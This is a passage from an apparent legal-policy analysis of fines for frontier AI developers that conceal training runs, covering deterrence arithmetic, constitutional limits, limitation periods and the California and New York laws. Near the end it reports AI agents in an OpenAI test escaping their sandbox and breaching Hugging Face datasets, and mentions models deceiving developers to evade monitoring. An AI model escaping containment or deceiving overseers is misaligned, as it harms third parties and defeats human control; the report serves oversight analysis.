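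The percentages applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that amounted to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Summaries of the bill tend to suggest a broader scope. If the example firm had hidden a run that caused none of these harms, California's attorney general would have had to show an imminent risk or threat to public safety to collect any of the $200 million. Otherwise, the main remedies were court orders, damages and legal fees.

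Late reports would have raised a similar problem. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights because of poor security, and the developer reports the theft a week late. The poor security may have caused the theft and so could trigger the 10% penalty, but the late report didn't cause it. Lawmakers could use SB 1047's method to calculate a penalty for a hidden run, but they would have to extend it to violations whose only immediate harm is leaving the government uninformed.

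### A multiple of the gain or the amount at stake

A fine set as a multiple of the firm's gain follows the economics of deterrence most closely. The multiple has to be at least one divided by the probability of detection, so the legislature only has to estimate that probability. A fine of twice the gain deters if authorities catch at least half of violators, but the multiple has to be four if they catch 25% and ten if they catch 10%. Federal criminal law allows fines of up to twice the gain or twice the victims' loss, but that maximum would be too low to deter the example firm.

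A court would still have to determine the gain, and that could be the longest part of the trial. If the firm's economists persuaded the court that a report wouldn't have delayed the release, the gain would shrink to $60 million, and a maximum fine of four times the gain would fall from $800 million to $240 million. The government might argue that the model's entire profit counts as gain.

Lawmakers can avoid that dispute by basing the fine on the value of the transaction. Export-control law caps the penalty at twice the value of an illegal sale. The federal duty to report foreign bank accounts is an even closer precedent. Someone who willfully fails to file can owe half the account's balance or about $100,000 before inflation adjustments, whichever is greater, regardless of how much tax they saved.

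A training run has no sale price or account balance, so its cost is the nearest equivalent. The statute would have to specify the cost of the whole run. Otherwise, a firm that trains on its own chips can argue that there was no transaction, and a firm that rents chips could sign contracts with ten data centers and claim that each missing report concerned only a tenth of the run. Cost is also an imprecise measure of the firm's gain. For the example firm, a fine of 40% of the run's cost is enough to deter, so a fine of twice the cost is five times what is needed.

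### The formulas applied to the example firm

The table treats the full $2 billion as computing cost and assumes that the violation qualifies for each penalty at its maximum.

| Basis | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at 25% detection | Share of the $800 million needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat cap | $1 million | $250,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% of compute cost | $200 million | $50 million | 25% |
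| Twice the gain | $400 million | $100 million | 50% |
| 30% of compute cost (repeat violation) | $600 million | $150 million | 75% |
| Four times the gain | $800 million | $200 million | 100% |
| 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.8 billion | $450 million | 225% |
| Twice the run's cost | $4 billion | $1 billion | 500% |

The 10% penalty happens to equal the $200 million gain, so it would deter the firm only if detection were certain. The 30% penalty is just enough if discovery also eliminates the gain, because the required fine then falls to $600 million. None of the formulas reaches the $4.8 billion that might be necessary if a report could lead to an order to halt the run.

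The ranking depends on the firm. With the same gain and odds, a fine of 3% of revenue is enough only for developers with revenue above about $27 billion, and a fine of 10% of compute cost only for runs whose compute costs more than $8 billion. A company with $6 billion in revenue could be fined at most $180 million under the revenue-based rule, less than the $200 million it stands to gain.

### Whose revenue counts

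Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue belongs to a conglomerate with $400 billion. Three percent of the laboratory's revenue is $60 million, and 3% of the group's is $12 billion. If the laboratory gains $200 million by hiding a run, a $60 million fine is far too little to deter it, and a $12 billion fine is 60 times the gain.

Article 101 of the AI Act refers to the provider's turnover and doesn't mention parents or affiliates. European competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking, and the Commission would probably want to do the same here. There is a good case for this, because the parent pays for the chips, profits from the model and can order its subsidiary to file. Without such a rule, a group could license its model to a sister company for a nominal fee and keep nearly all the revenue out of the provider's turnover. But a parent's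 income from advertising or groceries has little to do with what it gained from a missing report.

American laws and bills refer to affiliates mainly to define which developers are covered. New York counts affiliates' revenue toward its $500 million threshold, but its fine is a flat sum. If Congress set the fine as a percentage of revenue, the definition of an affiliate could change it by billions of dollars. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) defines control as 25% of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or any other controlling influence. An investor with $300 billion in revenue and 26% of a laboratory's votes would be an affiliate, and including its revenue would raise a 3% cap by $9 billion. An investor with 24% of the votes and no other form of control would add nothing to the cap, so investors would have a reason to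 stay below 25%.

SB 1047 took a narrower approach. Courts were to ignore the boundaries between affiliated companies only if the companies had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure would prevent the state from collecting. This test would apply to an empty subsidiary that a group created to run the training, but not to a laboratory that a conglomerate bought years earlier for ordinary reasons. However, the state would have to prove what the owners intended.

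### Developers that spend billions and sell little

For a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no revenue, 3% of turnover is zero, so Europe's alternative cap of €15 million applies. If the laboratory spends $2 billion on a run, a cap of 10% of compute cost would allow a fine of up to $200 million. A law that used the higher of the revenue and compute caps would cover both this laboratory and the example firm, and a developer would have to manipulate both its revenue and its compute cost to reduce the maximum fine.

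Research spending is another possible base. Ball's draft covers developers that, with their affiliates, have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months, including staff, data and contractors but excluding general overhead. The draft uses this spending only to decide who must publish a safety framework. If a law also used it to calculate fines, and the laboratory had spent its whole $5 billion on research, a 16% cap would allow a fine of up to $800 million. Because the base includes staff and data as well as chips, a firm couldn't shrink it much by training more efficiently, though it might relabel some research as overhead.

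### From the maximum to the actual fine

A maximum fine deters firms only if they expect a fine somewhere near it. If authorities normally imposed a tenth of Europe's cap for deliberate concealment, the example firm would pay $180 million when caught, or an average of $45 million after allowing for the chance of not being caught. The Commission would have to impose 44% of the maximum to reach a fine of $800 million.

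Article 101 requires the Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and to keep the fine proportionate. The Commission must also take account of commitments the firm has made, including those in the EU's voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed that code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on review, so an appeal carries some risk for the firm.

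European privacy law suggests how far actual fines might fall below the maximum. It caps fines at 4% of worldwide turnover, but the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1% of the company's revenue.

A law with a single maximum fine has to allow fines below it, because a maximum high enough for a firm that hides a run on purpose would be absurd for one whose engineer filed two days late. Under American statutes, courts must often consider the seriousness of the violation, the firm's history, its good faith and its ability to pay. As a result, firms can't predict the fine, and a well-funded legal team can argue over every factor.

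### The Excessive Fines Clause

In the United States, the Eighth Amendment's ban on "excessive fines" also limits the penalty. The Supreme Court has applied the ban to civil payments that are at least partly punishment, in *Austin v. United States* (1993), and to the states, in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). The leading case on what counts as excessive, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), concerned a failure to file a required form.

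The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional to the gravity of a defendant's offense". Hosep Bajakajian had tried to fly out of Los Angeles in 1994 with $357,144 in cash and hadn't reported it, although the law requires a report from anyone taking more than $10,000 out of the country. The money was lawful, and he was carrying it to repay a lawful debt. The government sought all of it, and the Court found that forfeiture grossly disproportional.

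The majority gave several reasons. His only crime was failing to report the cash, since taking it abroad was legal. He wasn't a money launderer, drug trafficker or tax evader, the law's main targets. The sentencing guidelines put his maximum fine at $5,000, about a seventieth of what the government wanted. The harm was also small, because the government had lost only the information that the money was leaving.

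A developer facing a $1.8 billion fine would point out that training a large model is legal, that the government lost only information, and that state laws punish similar failures with fines of $1 million. It would also argue that 3% of revenue is no more related to the harm than the amount of cash in Bajakajian's luggage was.

The government has good answers to the claim that such a fine is excessive. A frontier developer that hides a run is the kind of offender the law targets. Hiding the run denies officials information they could have used to prepare for a dangerous model, which may matter far more than the failure to report cash in *Bajakajian*. The Court also said in that case that the choice of punishment belongs first to the legislature, and lower courts often presume that a fine within the statutory maximum is constitutional.

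Federal appeals courts disagree about whether penalties for unreported foreign bank accounts are fines under the Excessive Fines Clause. In *United States v. Toth* (2022), one court held that a penalty of about $2.2 million, half the balance of a Swiss account, wasn't a fine. In *United States v. Schwarzbaum* (2024), another court held that such penalties are fines, but still upheld most of a penalty of about $12 million. It struck down only the $300,000 imposed for an account that held about $16,000. Courts will apparently accept a large penalty for a missing form if it bears some relation to the amount hidden.

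On that reasoning, an $800 million fine for deliberate concealment would have a reasonable chance of surviving. It is four times the firm's gain and 40% of the cost of the hidden run. The multiple of four is harder to defend, because *Bajakajian* compares the fine with the offender's own conduct and doesn't mention offenders who got away. The nearest support is *BMW v. Gore* (1996), where the Court said that hard-to-detect harm can justify a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, but that case applied a different clause to a private lawsuit.

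The same $800 million fine for an honest miscount would probably violate the Excessive Fines Clause. The firm's wealth might not justify the fine, since the Supreme Court has left open whether a defendant's ability to pay matters. Congress could reduce the risk by capping fines for careless violations at a few million dollars and using the revenue or gain formula only for firms that knew they had to report.

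## Counting violations: daily penalties, time limits and the right to a jury

A penalty of $1 million per violation could cost the example firm $1 million or $800 million, depending on what counts as a violation. A hidden training run could be one violation, one per missing report, or one per day a report is overdue.

In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), counting violations by account rather than by report changed the penalty by a factor of 54. Alexandru Bittner failed for five years to file the yearly report of his foreign bank accounts, and the law allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each non-willful violation. The government counted each account on each missing report as a violation, for a total of 272, and demanded $2.72 million. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that each missing report was one violation, however many accounts belonged on it, so Bittner owed at most $50,000. By the same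 reasoning, a developer that left four training runs out of one quarterly report would have committed one violation.

### The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties

Section 4(j) of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the bill's reporting section, and "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation." Section 4(k)(6) sets a much smaller penalty for large frontier developers that fail to register. They owe $10,000 for each day that they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and the same daily amount if they put false information in the statement or pay the registration fee late.

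Since the bill doesn't require notice of a training run, the table applies the bill's penalties to a rule like the 2024 BIS proposal. If companies report quarterly and look six months ahead, a 100-day run starting on May 1 belongs in the January, April and July reports. For simplicity, the table counts all three as overdue for the whole period.

| What counts as a violation | Maximum after 100 days | Maximum after 800 days |
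| --- | --- | --- |
| The run, at $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each of three missing reports, at $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Each day, at $10,000 | $1 million | $8 million |
| Each day, at $1 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| Each day for each of three reports, at $1 million | $300 million | $2.4 billion |

With a single count at $1 million a day, the example firm would have to fail to report for 800 days before the maximum penalty reached the $800 million needed to deter it. If officials always found hidden runs within 100 days, the maximum would never exceed $100 million.

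Daily penalties can also discourage a guilty firm from confessing. Suppose the example firm considers confessing on day 300. If it confesses, it is certain to face a penalty of up to $300 million. If it stays silent until day 800, it has a 25% chance of owing $800 million, an expected penalty of $200 million. A firm that considers only money will stay silent unless it expects a court to be lenient if it confesses.

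### Whether both penalties apply

The bill puts the registration duty in the same section as the other reporting duties, and the $1 million penalty covers any violation of "this section." Under a literal reading, a firm that trained for 100 days without registering could owe $1 million under one clause and up to $100 million under the other. The bill doesn't specify whether the smaller penalty replaces the larger one or adds to it.

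The firm would rely on the rule that a specific provision prevails over a general one, which the Supreme Court applied in *RadLAX Gateway Hotel v. Amalgamated Bank* (2012). It would add that a $10,000 penalty has little point if the same violation already carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The government could answer that $1 million is a maximum and a judge may impose far less, while the fixed $10,000 guarantees a minimum. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan slightly helps the government, because it describes a penalty of up to $1 million a day for the section as a whole and doesn't mention the $10,000. The firm probably has the better argument, because the bill gives registration its own penalty clause, though Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the bill.

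A firm that registers and then hides a run owes nothing under the $10,000 clause, because the disclosure statement doesn't have to cover training runs. The smaller penalty therefore matters mostly for a developer that hides its own existence or forgets to renew.

### Daily penalties in other laws

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is harsher. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A violator "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation." The bill sets no maximum, so the fine would be at least $100 million for a 100-day violation and at least $800 million for an 800-day violation.

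A minimum penalty removes the discretion that makes the House bill tolerable for honest mistakes. A developer that sends its training data ten days late because of a clerical error would owe at least $10 million, and a judge who thought this excessive could reduce it only by finding the law unconstitutional as applied. The penalty clause also doesn't specify who enforces it or what state of mind a violation requires, and the word "fined" leaves it unclear whether the penalty is civil or criminal.

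The federal merger-notification law, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, has a longer record. Companies must notify the government before large acquisitions and wait, usually for 30 days. The maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $5.3 million for 100 days and $42 million for 800.

In December 2013, Berkshire Hathaway converted notes issued by USG, a maker of building materials, into shares without making the filing that merger law required. It made a corrective filing in early January, and the waiting period ended on February 3, 2014. Berkshire paid $896,000 to settle the case, equal to 56 days at the maximum daily penalty of $16,000 then in force. The government had warned Berkshire, without fining it, after an earlier missed filing. The settlement was less than three minutes of the company's revenue that year. Purchases of shares in a public company usually become public, which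 helps officials detect missed merger filings, but they would not have that help with a secret training run.

### The five-year limit

The government can't collect a daily penalty if it sues too late. The penalty clauses in the FRONTIER Act set no deadline for a suit, so the general rule in section 2462 of title 28 of the United States Code, *Time for commencing proceedings* (2021), would apply. Unless Congress has provided otherwise, the government must sue for a civil penalty within five years of the date "when the claim first accrued."

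In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had sued in 2008 over mutual fund trading that ended in 2002. It argued that the five years should start when it discovers a fraud, or reasonably could have. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they start when the fraud occurs. Courts often give private victims extra time because people who don't know they have been cheated have no reason to investigate, but the SEC's job is to investigate, and it has the power to demand records. The Court added that penalties are punishment, so defendants should know when they no longer face them, and that it is hard to establish when a large agency "knew" something.

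The ruling interprets the general five-year statute, which doesn't vary with how much an agency can observe. The same limit would therefore apply to an AI regulator, though the regulator could fairly object that it depends on the reports the firm withheld. The Court left open whether further steps to conceal a violation pause the five-year period, because the SEC had dropped that argument. A firm that only stayed silent would therefore be in a stronger position than one that also deleted its training logs.

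The limit also applies when agencies impose fines themselves. In *3M v. Browner*, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1994), a federal appeals court considered penalties against 3M for importing chemicals without the required notices. The chemicals law set no deadline for the Environmental Protection Agency to start its own penalty case, and the court applied the five-year rule, counting from the date of the violation.

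Foreign developers may get less protection from the five-year time limit, which applies only if the offender was "found within the United States" during that period so that the government could serve legal papers. In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), a federal trial court let a case against three Hungarian executives go ahead partly because they had not been found there.

### When a violation continues

A continuing violation is a breach that goes on until someone corrects it. If hiding a training run is a continuing violation, penalties keep accumulating after the reporting deadline, and the five-year time limit doesn't expire while the firm stays silent. Courts are reluctant to read laws this way.

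The leading case is *Toussie v. United States* (1970). Robert Toussie had to register for the draft within days of turning 18 in 1959 and never did. Prosecutors charged him in 1967. They argued that he broke the law again each day he failed to register, and a regulation did make the duty a continuing one. The Supreme Court held that the crime was complete in 1959, so the charge came too late. It said courts should treat a crime as continuing only if the statute's explicit language compels that reading or the nature of the crime makes clear that Congress must have intended it.

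A daily penalty clause may not be explicit enough to make an ongoing failure a new violation each day. The Clean Air Act has daily penalties, but in *United States v. Midwest Generation* (2013) a federal appeals court rejected a suit over power plants that an earlier owner had modified in the 1990s without the required permits. The court reasoned that the duty was to get a permit before construction, so the violation was complete once work began. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Its transparency report is due by the day a model is released, so a firm that never published one could argue that it broke the law once, on that day, and owes at most $1 million. The government would reply that the violation continues because the firm still owes the report. The government would have an easier case on the safety framework, because a large developer must "comply with" it at all times.

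Foreign-agent registration cases show that the time limit for prosecution can start running before a person registers, even when the law calls the failure a "continuing" offense. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register, and expressly makes failure to register a continuing offense for as long as the failure exists. Prosecutors accused John McGoff, a newspaper publisher, of secretly working for South Africa in the 1970s. In *United States v. McGoff* (1987), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the five-year limit began when McGoff stopped being an agent, since nobody has a duty to register after the work ends.

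The same court went further in *Attorney General v. Wynn* (2024). The Justice Department had sued in 2022, seeking no fine, to make the casino developer Steve Wynn register for work he had allegedly done for China in 2017. The court ruled that the duty to register had ended with the alleged work, so the government could no longer force him to register.

This reasoning could seriously weaken a training-run law. A firm that must report runs "under way or planned" could argue that it has nothing left to report once the run is over. It could hide the run for 100 days, then wait for the five-year time limit on enforcement to expire.

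### A run finished in 2027 and found in 2033

Suppose the example firm trains a model from March 1 to June 8, 2027, and its report is due on the first day. It retires the model on December 31, 2029. A former engineer reveals the run in early 2033, and the government sues on March 1 of that year, seeking $1 million for each day of violation.

| When the duty to report ends | Last day to sue | Maximum penalty in the 2033 suit |
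| --- | --- | --- |
| On the due date | March 1, 2032 | $0 |
| When training ends | June 8, 2032 | $0 |
| When the firm retires the model | December 31, 2034 | $671 million |
| When the firm files the report | None while the firm stays silent | About $1.8 billion |

The two larger figures include only days from March 1, 2028 onward. If each day is a separate violation, each has its own five-year time limit, and that limit has expired for the earlier days. If a court treated the entire failure to report as one continuous violation, the last figure would rise to about $2.2 billion, more than the training run cost.

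The firm's conduct is the same in every row, so its lawyers would focus mainly on the wording of the duty. A legislature concerned about hidden training runs should do the same.

### Drafting a law that reaches old runs

The most direct fix is for the law to require a developer to report every covered run and to state that this duty lasts until the developer files, even if training has ended or the model is no longer in use. Combined with a clause making each day of delay a separate violation, this would address both *Toussie* and *McGoff*.

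But if liability never ends, a firm that miscounted its operations in good faith in 2027 could face a ruinous claim in 2045, after the engineers have left and the logs are gone. After *Toussie*, Congress changed the draft law to give prosecutors five years from a man's 26th birthday or from the day he registers, whichever comes first. A training-run law could similarly end the duty to report a fixed number of years after the run.

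Congress could also write a discovery rule, because the five-year limit applies only where Congress has not set another. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, allows six years from the violation or three years from when the responsible official knew or should have known the facts, whichever is later, but never more than ten years from the violation. For the hidden 2027 run, the same rule would give the government until early 2036. A simpler option is a longer fixed limit. In 2024, Congress extended the limit from five years to ten for violations of the law behind most economic sanctions.

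A longer time limit for lawsuits requires longer record-keeping. The FRONTIER Act requires firms to keep redacted passages and the materials behind outside assessments for at least five years, and audit reports until five years after a model leaves deployment. If the government can sue after nine years, developers should have to keep training logs for ten years.

A cap on the total penalty would reduce the risk of an unconstitutional fine. At $1 million a day, a cap of 40% of the run's cost would stop the example firm's penalty from growing past $800 million, which it would reach on day 800. Investigators who are short of time can ask a firm to sign an agreement that pauses the time limit for suing. Firms often agree because the alternative is an immediate lawsuit.

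### Judges, juries and the number of days

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary who receives the reports can't fine anyone. The Attorney General has to sue in federal court. A state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports may also sue, normally after notifying the federal government. Once the federal government has sued a firm, no state can start a new suit over the same violations, and any earlier state suit is put on hold.

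In such a suit, the firm can demand a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law," and in *Tull v. United States* (1987) the Supreme Court applied it to civil penalties. The government had accused Edward Tull, a Virginia real estate developer, of filling wetlands without a permit. At $10,000 a day, the maximum penalty exceeded $22 million. The Court held that a defendant who asks for a jury must have one to decide liability, but that a judge may set the amount of the penalty. A jury would therefore decide whether the example firm's run passed 10^26 operations, after hearing conflicting expert testimony about chip speeds.

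The number of days a violation lasted fixes the maximum penalty, and it is less clear who decides that number. In criminal cases the jury does, because the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) that a jury must find any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. Prosecutors in that case accused a gas company of storing mercury without a permit for 762 days. The fine was up to $50,000 a day, so the trial judge put the maximum at $38.1 million, although the jury had never been asked to find the number of days. In a civil case, *Tull* might allow the judge to count the days, but a careful government lawyer would ask the jury to find the dates.

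### Fines imposed by an agency

Agencies often prefer to impose fines themselves, because their hearings are faster and cheaper than trials. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) made it much harder for them to do so. The SEC had used its own process to fine George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for securities fraud. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury in federal court. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes.

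The Constitution still allows agencies to decide some cases about "public rights" without a jury, such as those involving immigration and foreign commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court had earlier allowed this for statutory duties unlike anything in the common law. A duty to report a training run is arguably that kind of duty. But a false report closely resembles fraud, and the Court in *Jarkesy* treated the punitive purpose of a civil penalty as the most important consideration. An agency that relied on this exception for an $800 million fine would be taking a large risk.

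The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026) offers agencies a safer route. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million, without a jury, for failing to protect customers' location data. On June 4, 2026, the Court upheld the procedure 8–1, reasoning that the FCC's orders didn't oblige the companies to pay.

If a company ignores such an order, the Justice Department may sue within five years of the order, and a jury then decides the case anew, giving no weight to the FCC's findings. Until the government wins, the FCC can't seize property, charge interest or hold the unpaid order against the company in other proceedings. The FCC may raise the underlying facts again in a later case, where the company can contest them.

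Justice Clarence Thomas agreed that the companies had a right to a jury before they could be forced to pay. He dissented because they had already paid over $100 million under orders that described payment as mandatory, and he wanted to give them another chance to contest the fines. The Congressional Research Service says more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. Before the ruling, the Cato Institute (2026) wrote that apparently no company had ever done so.

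### What the ruling means for an AI regulator

Congress could let the Under Secretary investigate a hidden run, hear the firm's defense and issue a penalty order, as the FCC does. The order would put the evidence on record and might lead to a settlement. But the example firm could also ignore the order and wait, since the Justice Department is free not to sue, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted.

That extra step lowers the detection probability. If the Justice Department takes up 60% of the cases it receives, the example firm's 25% chance of having to pay falls to 15%, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from $800 million to $1.33 billion. Prosecutors might decline a case because they lack staff or because the White House wants good relations with the developer.

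A two-step process can also take years. News reports exposed the phone companies' practices in 2018, the FCC issued its first notices in 2020 and its final orders in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. In market manipulation cases, federal energy regulators similarly assess a penalty first and then have to sue to enforce it, as the Ninth Circuit described in a 2023 case against the trading company Vitol. In *FERC v. Powhatan Energy Fund* (2020), another appeals court held that the five-year limit for such a suit began only after the agency had finished its own required steps. If an agency started its case four years after a violation and took two years to finish it, the Justice Department could therefore have until year 11 to sue. The Cato Institute objected that the government was calling the FCC's process "enforcement" to meet the time limit and merely "initial" to avoid a jury.

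Congress could shorten the process by letting the regulator's own lawyers go straight to court, an option the Congressional Research Service discusses. Congress could also let the developer choose between an agency hearing and a jury trial. A developer worried about its trade secrets might well choose the hearing, but one that expected to lose on the facts would have good reason to choose a jury trial because it is slower.

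## California and New York: the penalties enacted and their first tests

California's SB 53 has allowed fines on large AI developers since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027. In both states, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Two disputes over OpenAI tested the California law in its first year. One concerned a model the company allegedly released without promised safeguards, and the other concerned a cyberattack by its AI agents.

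### California's four triggers

The penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, is two sentences long. It lets the state's attorney general, and nobody else, seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish a required document, or to send it to the state, in a form that complies with the law
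- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, the published plan for managing catastrophic risk

The amount depends on "the severity of the violation" and can't exceed $1 million per violation.

Developers with revenue of $500 million or less have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion but has little revenue could ignore the 15-day deadline for reporting a deadly incident and owe no penalty under this section.

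The clause doesn't raise the maximum penalty for each day a report is late, so a firm that reports an incident a day late faces the same $1 million maximum as one that never reports it. A judge could treat never reporting as more severe, but a firm that has missed the deadline still has little financial reason to come forward. The clause also sets no higher maximum for repeat violations, requires no particular state of mind and doesn't define severity, which could refer to the harm that followed, the length of the delay or the firm's intent.

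The clause also sets no deadline for suing. California law generally gives the state one year to sue over statutory penalties, compared with five years under federal law. If that one-year limit applies here, a firm that keeps an incident secret for long enough may escape the penalty.

Violations are easy to count when documents are missing. A developer that never sends three quarterly summaries of its internal risks could owe up to $3 million. Violations of the framework are harder to count, because releasing a model without five promised safeguards might be one violation or five.

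Under SB 53, each developer writes its own framework. The law lists topics that the framework must address but doesn't prescribe how strict it has to be, and the developer can change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that makes many specific promises can therefore violate the law in more ways than one that makes a few vague promises.

### How the California cap fell from $10 million

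An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists the cut to $1 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns." The changes also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and ended the attorney general's power to adjust, by regulation, which developers the law covers. They also limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

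Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff called the bill "very light-touch."

Even if SB 53 required the example firm to report its training run, the lower cap would make little difference to the firm, because a $10 million cap would also be far below the $800 million needed to deter it. The new definition of an incident mattered more because it determined whether developers had to report at all.

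### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and wrote that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amendment, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the whole article and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

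Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the triggers for New York's penalties closely match California's and that only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. Davis Wright Tremaine describes fines as "starting at" $1 million, which would make that a minimum, but Wiley Rein treats $1 million as a maximum, which fits the California model New York was copying.

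It is unclear when the higher cap for later violations begins to apply. A developer that misses three quarterly summaries before anyone sues could face a maximum penalty of $7 million if the second and third omissions count as subsequent violations, or $3 million if a violation is subsequent only after a court has penalized an earlier one.

The larger difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office receives incident reports and quarterly risk summaries and can pass them to the attorney general. A developer needs the office's agreement to send summaries less often, whereas in California it can set its own reasonable schedule. Large developers pay the office's costs, so its budget depends less on the legislature's annual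 priorities.

The office can also write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements" for safety and transparency, according to Wiley Rein. It could try to use that power to require notice of training runs. A developer would probably challenge such a rule, arguing that only the legislature can create so large a duty.

New York also has a daily penalty, but only for registration. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the firm's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the firm must renew it every two years or after a material change. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day a firm fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it.

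The example firm takes in $1,000 about every half second. It would owe $365,000 in daily penalties for a full year without a statement. But under the section, these penalties are "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the RAISE Act, which avoids the dispute over double penalties that the wording of the federal FRONTIER Act leaves open. A firm that stayed unregistered for 100 days could owe the office $100,000 and up to $1 million more in a suit by the attorney general.

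The office can impose the daily penalty itself. *Jarkesy* doesn't prevent this, because that decision limited the SEC under the Seventh Amendment, which doesn't apply to the states.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level, such as measures to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

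OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, according to the company. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

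Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also argued that the company couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led public tests of autonomy.

A court would have to decide how to read a rule that the defendant wrote. Courts usually interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but an ambiguous penal law in favor of the defendant, and both principles arguably apply here. If a developer can settle the meaning of a promise in a document it publishes on release day, the promise doesn't constrain it much. But OpenAI may have meant the narrower promise all along, and a fine for violating a stricter reading would encourage other developers to write less.

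The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty or settlement appears to have followed. If the one-year limit applies, the state has until early February 2027 to sue for a penalty over the release.

SB 53's penalty clause mentions only the severity of a violation, so a single violation could cost OpenAI at most $1 million however long it lasted. Nolan, by contrast, reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars depending on both severity and duration. If a new model earns $20 million a day in profit, as in the earlier example, delaying it by one day to add safeguards would cost 20 times the $1 million maximum. SB 53 clearly covered the alleged conduct, and the weakness in this case was the size of the fine.

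### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, the AI hosting site. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later.

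SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. The law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Incident | What must also be true |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | It results in harm |
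| The developer loses control of a model | It causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It materially increases catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior |

The loss of control didn't count because nobody was hurt. This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the attack caused no harm on that scale.

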